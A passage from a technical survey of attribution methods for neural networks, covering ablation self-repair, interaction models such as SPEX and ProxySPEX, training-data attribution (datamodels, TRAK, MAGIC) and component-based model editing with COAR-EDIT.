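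McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might have trained a network to work with parts missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the study to single heads and ordinary training text, and described the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

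These findings suggest that networks have backup components that activate when another component is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that later components were already responding to the ablated component in proportion to its signal, and that ablation merely changes that signal. All-or-nothing ablation cannot distinguish the two explanations because it gives only one measurement besides the intact model, so the paper's experiments vary the strength of the intervention.

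1. Take a true statement and a false one that differ only in the fact they assert, and ask a language model whether each is true. The output is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.
2. Find the core, the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict. In the four models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the core accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the margin.
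3. Set each core neuron to $m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$, where $m$ is the midpoint of its values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its original value. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the other statement's value.
4. With the core held at that dose, give one later component its value from the other statement, taken from a run with the matching dose. The resulting fall in the margin is that component's contribution, $E(\lambda)$.

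If a later component were a spare part, its contribution would stay level until the core's signal had fallen far enough, and then rise. What the experiments found was close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the core. Of 81 later components, most of them single neurons, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for the other 16.

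When the core was intact, one counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin by 2.1, summed over both statements. When the core took its value from the other statement, the same neuron raised the margin by 1.1. The neuron had been opposing the core, and weakening the core removed that opposition.

The lines were fitted to responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1. At doses of ½ and −½, they explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, though a slight curve predicted these responses better. This is good evidence against an abrupt switch, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly straight, and beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off. The 81 components came from a search for parts whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth, so the high share of counterweights may not hold for the rest of the network or for other tasks.

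A test on GPT-2 small is useful because other researchers had already chosen the task and the heads. Two name movers served as the core, and ten heads of the circuit lay in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the line and were counterweights, including five of the seven backup name movers. One head's response was curved at first, because it received the core's signal largely through another head. Holding that other head at the same dose as the core straightened the line and made the slope nearly four times as steep, which shows that the interaction between two parts can depend on a third.

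### Reading a weight when other parts compensate

In a component model, a counterweight is a component that interacts with the core. For example, a neuron's own contribution might be −0.2 and its slope −0.7, close to the values for the Gemma neuron on a single statement. The effect of keeping the neuron is then −0.9 while the core is intact, −0.2 if an ablation moves the core to the midpoint, and +0.5 if the core takes the other statement's value.

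A linear component model gives the neuron only one regression weight for all these cases, and that weight depends on how often the experimenter moves the core to the midpoint. It is about −0.87 if the experimenter does so in 5 per cent of runs and −0.55 if they do so in half. Removing the neuron because of its negative weight would raise the margin in the intact model, but it would also remove the part that limits the damage when the core fails.

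Compensation also affects the core's own weight, which measures only the effect that remains after it. With the core fully swapped, the Gemma neuron alone restored 17 per cent of the lost margin on true statements and 25 per cent on false ones.

Ordinary ablations also go beyond the range where the linear approximation holds. Replacing the activations of the two core name mover heads with their means took them outside the natural range on 8 per cent of sentence pairs for one head and 40 per cent for the other. Deleting a large activation also causes the network's final normalisation to scale up whatever remains. This rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in the cases the paper checked, but those experiments swapped values instead of deleting them.

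### The Fourier expansion

A component model that includes interactions needs terms for groups of components. One way to write them is the Fourier expansion, which represents any function of subsets as a sum of simple patterns. Let $S$ be the set of components that remain, out of $n$, and $f(S)$ the output. Then

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|T \cap S|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S).$$

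Each group $T$ has one coefficient, $F(T)$. It is added to the sum if an even number of the group's members remain and subtracted if an odd number do.

The two redundant heads from the start of this section give outputs of 0 with neither head, 3 with only head 1, 3 with only head 2, and 4 with both. Their coefficients are

$$\begin{aligned}
F(\emptyset) &= (0 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5,\\
F(\{1\}) &= (0 - 3 + 3 - 4)/4 = -1,\\
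F(\{2\}) &= (0 + 3 - 3 - 4)/4 = -1,\\
F(\{1,2\}) &= (0 - 3 - 3 + 4)/4 = -0.5.
\end{aligned}$$

If only head 1 remains, the coefficients for $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ change sign, and the sum is $2.5 + 1 - 1 + 0.5 = 3$, which is correct. The single-head coefficients are negative for helpful heads because of the sign convention. Multiplying them by −2 gives the weights of a linear model fitted with half the components ablated, so each head gets a weight of 2.

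The pair coefficient is the interaction. It is −0.5 for the redundant heads and would be +1 for the two heads that only work together. Without the pair term, the model for the redundant heads predicts 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5, each off by 0.5.

When every subset is equally likely, the terms are uncorrelated, and each term's share of the variance in output is proportional to the square of its coefficient. The two single terms contribute 1 each and the pair contributes 0.25, so the linear part explains $2/2.25$, or 89 per cent, of the variance.

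With more than two components, interactions between pairs may not be enough to describe the output. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an output that is 1 when an odd number of three parts are present and 0 otherwise. Knowing whether two of the parts are present doesn't help predict the output. Some standard scores for pairs are zero here, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus ¼. The Fourier expansion represents the function exactly with a constant of ½ and a coefficient of −½ for the group of three.

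A single score for a pair can also average over situations in which its members behave differently. Aghilar and colleagues record three values for each part: how much it helps on its own, in its least favourable context and in its most favourable context. The drop from its value alone to its lowest value measures redundancy, and the rise from its value alone to its highest value measures synergy, the gain from working with other parts. Their method separated redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs in GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. They could run all 1,024 subsets because they studied only ten heads, and each additional head would have doubled the number of subsets.

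For larger networks, researchers assume that the function is sparse and has low degree. A function is sparse if nearly all of its $2^n$ Fourier coefficients are close to zero, and it has low degree if the large coefficients belong to small groups of components. A linear component model is an extreme case, with coefficients only for the constant and the single components. Low degree alone leaves many candidates, because 96 heads form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 groups of three. A practical method has to find the few groups that matter without listing them all.

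### SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for pieces of a language model's input. Its example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, so they don't show that the positive meaning comes from the two words together. The same mathematics applies when the parts are attention heads.

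SPEX chooses batches of masks, rather than masking parts at random, to collapse the huge number of Fourier coefficients into a few hundred sums. Because few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then runs the same batch again with some parts flipped from masked to present, or from present to masked. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped parts.

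After several different flips, the pattern of sign changes identifies the group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the sums and searches again, because this may isolate other coefficients.

SPEX works with about 1,000 input parts, while methods that list every possible interaction can handle only about 20. Across three text datasets, it reconstructed language models' outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that give each part a single score. But it needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with only 100 parts, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

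### ProxySPEX step by step

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs by using another regularity. In their tests, important interactions were mostly hierarchical: if a group of three parts had a large coefficient, its pairs and single parts usually did too. When they took the groups with the largest coefficients for reviews and captioned images and removed one member from each, the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest in more than 80 per cent of cases.

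ProxySPEX uses decision trees to find such interactions. Each split in a tree tests whether a particular part is present, so a path through three splits can represent a three-way interaction. The method has five steps.

1. Draw random masks, with each subset of parts equally likely, and run the model on each one.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are hundreds or thousands of trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the fit on data held back from it, chooses their number and depth.
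3. Calculate the exact Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees.
4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in two tests on inputs. A new regression can then adjust their values if this improves the cross-validation error.
5. Use the remaining coefficients to find the best set of parts to remove or keep.

The calculation in step 3 starts at the leaves of a tree and works upwards. Suppose a tree reproduces the outputs for the two redundant heads exactly, and splits first on head 1 and then on head 2. If head 1 is absent, the outputs are 0 and 3, which gives a constant of 1.5 and a coefficient of −1.5 for head 2. If head 1 is present, the outputs are 3 and 4, which gives 3.5 and −0.5. The averages of the two branches, 2.5 and −1, are the constant and the coefficient for head 2. Half the differences, −1 and −0.5, are the coefficients for head 1 and for the pair. These match the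 values found by hand. If there are many trees, their coefficients are added together.

Step 5 is harder here because the value of keeping one head depends on which others remain, so one cannot just sort the weights as with a linear component model. The function for the two heads can also be written as $3x_1 + 3x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_i$ is 1 if head $i$ remains and 0 otherwise. Butler and colleagues replace each product with a new variable $y$ that must be 0 or 1. The constraints $y \le x_1$, $y \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1 + y$ force $y$ to equal the product. The function is now linear, so standard integer programming software can find the best set of any chosen size.

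### Measuring faithfulness

Butler and colleagues measure how well a fitted function $\hat f$ predicts the true outputs with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat f(S) - f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S) - \bar f\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output over all subsets. They call this faithfulness. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. Running every subset is impossible, so they estimate it from 1,000 random masks for each input.

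$R^2$ is a stricter measure than the Pearson correlation that Shah and colleagues used for COAR, because it also falls when predictions have the wrong scale or a constant offset. The masks also differ. When every subset is equally likely, a typical one lacks about half the parts, while COAR's tests removed 1 to 15 per cent. The two sets of results are therefore not comparable.

When the parts were words, sentences or image patches, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than the lasso, which fitted one weight per part. It was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped. These gains were measured on parts of the input and may not carry over to parts of the network.

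In a separate case study, ProxySPEX treated the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset as the parts. It used the results of 300,000 trained models to find near-duplicate images with overlapping effects and images that mattered only in combination.

### Attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, with 96 heads in each group. The task was 231 multiple-choice questions on American history from the MMLU benchmark. They used the model's accuracy on 120 of them as the output and kept the other 111 as a test.

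For each group of layers, they ablated 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU. They fitted ProxySPEX and the lasso to the results and used each to choose which heads to keep. For a third method, best-of-N, they tried 5,000 random sets of the required size and selected the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 questions.

Networks pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with either alternative, for all three groups of layers and at each level of pruning reported. This suggests that accounting for interactions helps in choosing which heads to keep. The study reports accuracy after pruning and not $R^2$, so it doesn't show how much better ProxySPEX predicts the effects of random ablations of heads. With 111 test questions, each question is worth almost a percentage point, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

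The fitted coefficients showed more interaction in deeper layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Part of this may come from the way heads were ablated. After zeroing some heads, Butler and colleagues divided the output of each layer's heads by the share that remained. This doubles the output when half of a layer's heads are left, and in a random set it typically multiplies the output by about 1.7 to 2.4. The effect of each head therefore depends on how many others remain in its layer, which adds some interaction within layers.

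The same rescaling rule applied at every depth, so it does not readily explain why interactions grew in the later layers. But the amount of interaction within a layer might be different without the rescaling. Measuring accuracy may add more interaction, because an answer changes only when the combined damage is large enough to flip it. The study also left all heads outside the chosen three layers intact, so it could not detect interactions between, say, an early head and a late one.

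### What the extra terms cost

Estimating interactions generally requires more measurements. For inputs with $n$ parts, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ masks. The 5,000 sets for 96 heads are at the top of that range. For the 22,720 filters of the ResNet-50, the bottom of the range would be about 660,000 runs, compared with the 100,000 that Shah and colleagues used for their linear model. This range is only a rough guide, and the study of training images found interactions with far fewer measurements per part.

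A component model with interaction terms is also harder to interpret. In a model with 200 coefficients, a head may appear in dozens of groups, and its effect depends on which other members of those groups remain. Converting the coefficients into a Banzhaf or Shapley value gives each head a single number but hides the interactions again.

Decision trees can also miss interactions that are not hierarchical. When the output depends on whether an odd number of three parts are present, splitting on any one part does not separate high outputs from low ones, so a tree built one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first. Trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten groups of five interacting parts, where no smaller subset of a group had any effect. The evidence that interactions are usually hierarchical comes from words and image patches, and nobody has yet shown the same for attention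 heads or filters.

### Deciding whether a linear model is enough

Some of a linear component model's error on held-out ablations may come from too few measurements rather than interactions. Fitting the model with half the measurements and then with all of them can separate the two causes. If the error is lower with all of them, more measurements will help. If the error barely changes and is still too large for the intended use, the linear form is more likely the problem.

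The next step is to fit boosted trees to the same measurements and test them on the same held-out ablations. If the trees have a clearly lower error than the linear model, interactions account for at least the difference. If they do no better, the effects could nearly add up, the trees could have too little data, or the interactions could be non-hierarchical. The size of the remaining error helps to distinguish these explanations. When an ablation sets parts to zero and the input is fixed, repeating the run gives the same output, so random noise cannot explain a large error.

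The held-out sets should resemble the ablations the researcher plans. Random sets rarely remove a particular pair of backup components together, so good average accuracy on those sets is weak evidence that the component model can predict the effect of removing both.

To check whether effects add within a particular group of related parts, it is better to ablate the group and compare the change in output with the sum of the parts' weights in the linear model. If only a few groups fail this check, adding terms for them to the linear model takes much less work than searching for every interaction in the network.

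## Training examples and input passages as the parts

The definition of a component model requires only a list of parts, a way to switch each one off, and a number to record, so the parts don't have to be inside the network. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) built the same kind of surrogate with training examples as the parts, two years before Shah and colleagues defined component modeling. Their surrogate, called a datamodel, estimates what a classifier would output on one photograph if it had been trained on only some of the training images. Its input is a list of zeros and ones, one per training image, like a component model's ablation vector.

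### Retraining on random subsets

To fit a datamodel, Ilyas and colleagues drew a random subset of the training set, trained a classifier on it from scratch, and recorded the classifier's correct-class margin on the target photograph. After many repetitions, they regressed the margins on which images each subset included, using a lasso penalty whose strength they chose separately for each target. All subsets in a regression were the same size. They used the same classifiers for every target, because they could run each classifier on any number of photographs.

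They used two datasets: CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, and Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images, with 21,404.

| Share of the training set in each subset | Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 | Classifiers trained on FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | – |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

On held-out subsets containing half of CIFAR-10, the predicted and true margins had a Pearson correlation above 0.99. This test was easier in two ways than the one on which COAR reached 0.74 with a ResNet-18. It pooled many photographs, so predicting which photographs are easy raises the correlation. Each true margin was also averaged over 100 classifiers trained on the same subset, which removes most of the noise. The linear relation still held within each of the three photographs that the paper plots separately.

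Without a penalty, a regression fitted to 300,000 training runs had a larger prediction error than one fitted to 10,000 runs with a well-chosen penalty, even though 10,000 is only a fifth of the number of weights. This makes sense if most training images have almost no effect on the model's output for a given photograph, since the regression then only has to identify the few that do.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested sets of images that someone might want to remove, whereas the held-out test of COAR used only random sets. For each target, they removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen in five ways. Some sets contained the images most similar to the target according to another network, and others contained those with the highest or lowest datamodel weights. The researchers then retrained without each set and compared the actual change in margin with the predicted change. The correlation,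 again pooled over targets, was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for FMoW.

That test also gives evidence about the constant $t$ that fixed-size subsets leave undetermined. Adding $t$ to every weight changes the predicted effect of removing $k$ images by $tk$, so a badly wrong $t$ would spoil the agreement between sets of 10 and sets of 1,280. The lasso tends to put the median weight at zero, which therefore seems to suit training data. There is less reason to expect this to suit filters, since every filter processes every photograph.

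Datamodels can also show how much a correct answer depends on a few training images. Ilyas and colleagues retrained without the 10, 20, 40 and more images with the largest datamodel weights, estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, and increased that estimate by a fifth as a precaution. For 20 per cent of the 300 CIFAR-10 test images they tried, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough to make the classifier wrong. The best alternative method for choosing images needed more than 600 removals. Retraining confirmed over 90 per cent of the datamodel estimates.

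### What changes when the parts are data

Removing a training example does not require choosing something to put in its place, as removing a model component does. A classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10 is an ordinary classifier and reached about 90 per cent accuracy, whereas a ResNet with half its filters set to zero would be useless.

Training is random, however. It starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same subset give different margins. If $f$ is the output of one run and $\hat f$ is the prediction, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

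$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A better datamodel can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the randomness of training. A datamodel therefore predicts the average result of a training procedure rather than the behaviour of any one model. The second term is zero for a component model with zero ablation and a fixed input.

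If a photograph of a tabby has a weight of 0.3 for some target, classifiers trained on that photograph have, on average, a margin 0.3 higher on the target than classifiers trained without it. The weight reflects how training on the photograph affects what a classifier learns, but it doesn't show which filters recognise the target or how they do it.

The largest practical difference is how long each measurement takes. If a GPU evaluates 10,000 small images a second, COAR's 50,000 ablations of the ResNet-18, each run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, would take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. For the datamodels, each classifier trained on half the data took 17 seconds to train on one A100 GPU, so training 300,000 of them would take 59 days. Evaluating them on the test images would add three and a half days, making the total about a hundred times as long as COAR's.

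The gap is much wider for a single test image, where the 50,000 forward passes take about four minutes and the training still takes 59 days, roughly 20,000 times as long. For a large language model, even a second training run may be too expensive.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

*DsDm* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, notes that the regression finds the right linear weights if it has enough runs, but that collecting them is expensive. Influence functions replace the runs with a calculation. Give each training example $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ in the training loss, normally 1 and 0 if the example is absent. The influence of the example on an output $f$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $w_i$ moves away from 1. If training finds the exact minimum $\theta^*$ of a suitably well-behaved loss, then

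$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^*),$$

where $L$ is the loss on one example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The gradient of $L$ gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns the push into a movement, which is small where the loss curves steeply, and the gradient of $f$ turns the movement into a change in output. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, print the formula without the minus sign, which gives the effect of lowering the weight instead of raising it.

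Suppose a model learns the average of its training data. On the data 2, 4 and 9 it learns 5, and the three influences are $-1$, $-\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac43$. The predicted output after removing the 9 is about 3.7, but the true output is 3, the average of 2 and 4. After removing both 4 and 9, the predicted output is 4 and the true output is 2. The errors are large because each example is a third of the data. With 50,000 similar examples, removing one would barely change the average, and the formula would be almost exact.

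Deep networks cause further problems for influence functions because training rarely stops at an exact minimum and the loss has many local minima. $H$ also has a row and a column for every parameter, so practical methods have to approximate it. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between influence-function scores and datamodel weights.

They also proposed a common test for such methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Suppose a method gives each training example a score $\tau_i$ for the target $z$. The tester draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of equal size, trains a model on each, and compares the outputs with the sums of the scores:

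$$\text{LDS}(z) = \rho\Big(\big\{f(z; S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the two lists. The final score is an average over many targets. Shah and colleagues later used the same held-out test for COAR, but with a different type of correlation. In both tests, attribution scores of entirely the wrong size can do well.

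TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced with the score, turns the network into a problem for which good formulas already exist.

1. Approximate the model's output as a linear function of its parameters, near their trained values. The classifier then becomes a logistic regression, a simple kind of linear classifier, whose inputs are the gradients of the original network.
2. Compress each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another.
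3. Compute each training example's score with a standard approximation for logistic regression. Examples that the model already classifies confidently get less weight.
4. Combine the results from several models, each trained on a random subset, to reduce the noise from training.
5. Shrink every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

With 100 models, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 on CIFAR-10, a rank correlation that leaves most of the ordering of the actual outputs unexplained. Those outputs came from models trained on subsets containing half the data, averaged over five models per subset. Across four tasks, TRAK did about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

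An experiment with TRAK shows why predicting the effect of removing a text differs from finding the source of a fact. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on short texts that earlier researchers had labelled with the facts each one states. Removing the texts that state a set of facts lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by 12 per cent, while removing the texts with the highest TRAK scores lowered it by 34 per cent. A model may work out a fact by combining two texts that do not state it, or it may learn a pattern of language. For example, a text that says a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian may help the model to call a person from Korea Korean.

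### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, which removes the variance term and limits the question to one specific model. Their method, MAGIC, computes the influence of each training example on that model exactly, without assuming that training reached a minimum. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that worked on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

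1. Train the model and save some of its intermediate states.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go back one training step. Work out how the weight of each example in that step's batch affected the output through that step, then carry the gradient back to the previous state.
4. Repeat until the start of training and add up the contributions of each example.

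Storing every state would take too much space, so the algorithm saves only some of them and rebuilds a missing state by repeating the updates from the last one saved before it. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to score demonstrations for training robots, describes this method.

The predicted output after removing a set $R$ is the original output minus the influences of the examples in $R$, so the influences, once computed, give a prediction for every possible set. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small language model. The best earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than chance on the second. MAGIC's predictions were also nearly the right size, which the LDS does not measure.

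Predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because the influence is a slope measured at the full dataset. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the slope only slightly, and many standard procedures are not. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the data's influence during those steps.

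MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through training for each target. The pass for one CIFAR-10 test image takes about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU. At that rate, the passes for all 10,000 test images would take 104 days, longer than training the 300,000 classifiers for the datamodels. MAGIC is therefore best suited to a few outputs or to a single overall measure, such as the robot's performance in GUILD.

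In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to spread the computation over many targets. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one backward pass can measure any weighted mixture of targets. Their method, SPELL, chooses mixtures one after another, then estimates each target's influences from the results. The table compares its scores with the others.

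| Method | Model and training data | Data removed | LDS | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 100 models | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.36 | Park and colleagues |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, instruction fine-tuning | 1% | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% / 5% | 0.91 / 0.78 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC | 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuning on children's stories | 1% / 5% | 0.995 / 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |
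| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 targets | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% / 5% | 0.45 / 0.37 | Chen and colleagues |
| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 targets | The same language model | 1% / 5% | 0.55 / 0.55 | Chen and colleagues |

TRAK's score and MAGIC's are not directly comparable, because removing half the data is a much larger change than removing 1 per cent. Even for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent removed, the two papers report different scores for MAGIC, 0.96 and 0.91, presumably because the classifiers were trained and tested differently. The language-model scores near 1 come from fine-tuning on only 2,048 examples and do not measure the effect of removing pretraining data. SPELL reached about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the backward passes.

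Chen and colleagues also present a second method, MAGE. Its results show that a method can estimate weights more accurately overall and still make less accurate predictions. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's error across the full table of influences was 16 per cent of the table's size, while SPELL's was 78 per cent. But SPELL had the higher LDS, 0.45 against MAGE's 0.34. Targets with large influences dominate the error measure, while the LDS counts every target equally.

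All these methods add up the effects of single examples. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) objects that this leaves an error that more computation can't remove, and that tests on random removals may miss the cases that matter. Suppose an artist wants to know whether a model would have produced a certain picture without her work. Answering her means predicting the effect of removing all her pictures, which may have taught the model the same things. A test that removes a random 1 per cent of the data removes only about 1 per cent of her pictures, so a high LDS is weak evidence about the effect of removing them all.

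Gunn's alternative also keeps the terms for pairs and larger groups of examples. With $n$ examples there are about $n^2$ terms for pairs alone, so the method stores only summaries of the terms, taken in random directions. In theory, a user can reduce the error as far as desired, but the computation and storage grow as one over the square of the error, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much of both. The proof assumes that the terms shrink quickly as the groups get larger, and Gunn has checked this only on microgpt, a minimal language model.

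### Pieces of the input

A researcher can also remove pieces of a trained model's input. LIME (2016) removes random pieces of one input, such as words, records the model's output each time, and fits a sparse linear model to the results. As in COAR, the linear model's variables are binary digits that indicate only whether each piece is present, and the fit applies to that one input.

ContextCite (2024) applies the same idea to the passages given to a language model before it answers. It leaves out random sets of passages, measures how probable the original answer remains, and fits a sparse linear regression. The weights estimate how much each passage supported the answer. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption because an answer often depends on only one or two of many passages. But if two passages state the same date, leaving out either one alone may change little, as with two backup heads.

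Each new answer needs its own set of runs, which becomes slow when a model writes thousands of words of reasoning and a user wants to know what supports each step. The AT2 method (2025) instead predicts the effects of removal from attention, the weights with which a language model draws on earlier text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, VSTREAM, for models that reason about images.

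VSTREAM first divides an image into regions, typically between 16 and 128. To switch off a region, it blocks all attention to that region in every layer. The effect is the fall in the log-probability of the words that the model originally wrote. For each region and step of reasoning, VSTREAM also records the average attention that each head paid to the region. In a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this gives a list $\mathbf{a}$ of 1,152 numbers, and the predicted effect of removing the region is

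$$\hat\Delta = w^\top \mathbf{a}.$$

The vector $w$ has one number per head and is the same for every image, which is the main difference from LIME and COAR. Fitting it took 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals each, and about four and a half hours on one GPU. Once $w$ is fitted, a new image needs no removals.

On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, VSTREAM had an average LDS of 0.72, about the same as the 0.71 of the best gradient-based method. VSTREAM took 0.024 seconds for every ten words or word pieces, while the gradient-based method took 2.6 seconds. Plain attention, averaged over all heads, scored 0.40. Attention therefore contains useful information about the effects of removal, but one has to learn which heads to use.

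These scores are not comparable with those for training data, because random scores reached an LDS of about 0.3 in this test when they should get about zero. This is probably because the test varied the number of regions it removed. If all the random scores are positive, their sum rises with the number of regions left, and so does the probability of the original words. Removing the same number of regions each time would prevent this effect.

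### One form for three kinds of attribution

Zhang and colleagues argue that methods for studying input features, training data and model components share three techniques and differ mainly in what they study. The table gives examples from their survey.

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image | Retrain without one example | Causal tracing |
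| Gradients | Integrated gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

They expect ideas to move between the three fields, and some already have. COAR closely follows the datamodels method. Both use random subsets of a fixed size, measure the correct-class margin, fit a linear regression for each example, and use one pool of measurements for all examples. ProxySPEX worked on input pieces, training images and attention heads with little change. The fields also share failures, since leave-one-out misses a duplicated training image just as it misses a backup head.

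However, a technique can lose most of its accuracy when applied to a new kind of part. Chen and colleagues found that MAGIC, which uses only gradients, had an LDS of 0.78 when 5 per cent of the training images were removed. Shah and colleagues' gradient method had a correlation of 0.17 when 5 per cent of a ResNet-50's filters were ablated. The comparison is rough, since the networks, the measures and the quality of the gradients differ. But removing one image in 50,000 usually changes training only slightly, so a gradient predicts the effect well, whereas setting a filter to zero is a large change, which a gradient predicts less well.

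Weights for passages, training examples and model components also describe the effects of different changes, even though they share the same form. Suppose a language model gives a wrong date. A passage in its context, some articles in its training data and a few attention heads may each have a large weight for that answer. Deleting the passage changes only this answer. Removing the articles and retraining produces a different model, and ablating the heads changes the existing model on every question that uses them. The weights cannot be added together, because the passage affects the answer only through the heads that process it, and training on the articles shaped those heads.

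## Using a component model to edit a model or locate a capability

The weights of a linear component model can also guide a search for a set of parts whose ablation would produce a desired change, such as correcting an error.

Changing a network's output is easy, because almost any large ablation will do it. The hard part is to change some outputs and leave the rest alone. Shah and colleagues therefore start from two groups of examples: targets, whose outputs should change, and references, whose outputs should stay the same. If $\mu_i(S)$ is the average weight of component $i$ over the examples in a group $S$, the component models predict that ablating the set $C'$ will change the group's average output by

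$$-\sum_{i \in C'} \mu_i(S).$$

To raise the outputs on the targets, one looks for components whose average weight is clearly negative on the targets and close to zero on the references.

Shah and colleagues edit networks only by ablating components, and they acknowledge that this is probably not the most effective method. They wanted to find out whether the component model's weights are useful for editing, not to compete with methods that retrain the network.

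### How COAR-EDIT chooses components

Their editing method, COAR-EDIT, has three steps.

1. Estimate COAR weights for every target and reference example.
2. For each component $c_i$, compare its weights on the targets $S_T$ with its weights on the references $S_R$:

$$\tau(c_i) = \frac{\mu_i(S_T) - \mu_i(S_R)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_T)}{|S_T|} + \dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_R)}{|S_R|}}},$$

where $\sigma_i^2(S)$ is the variance of the component's weights across the group and $|S|$ is the number of examples in it.

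3. To raise the outputs on the targets, ablate the $k$ components with the most negative values of $\tau$. To lower them, ablate the $k$ components with the highest values.

The formula is the statistic of a two-sample t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its sampling error.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter has weights of −0.30, −0.10, −0.25 and −0.15 on four target photographs, and of 0.02, −0.02, 0.04 and 0.00 on four reference photographs. The averages are −0.20 and 0.01, and the variances are 0.00625 and 0.0005, so

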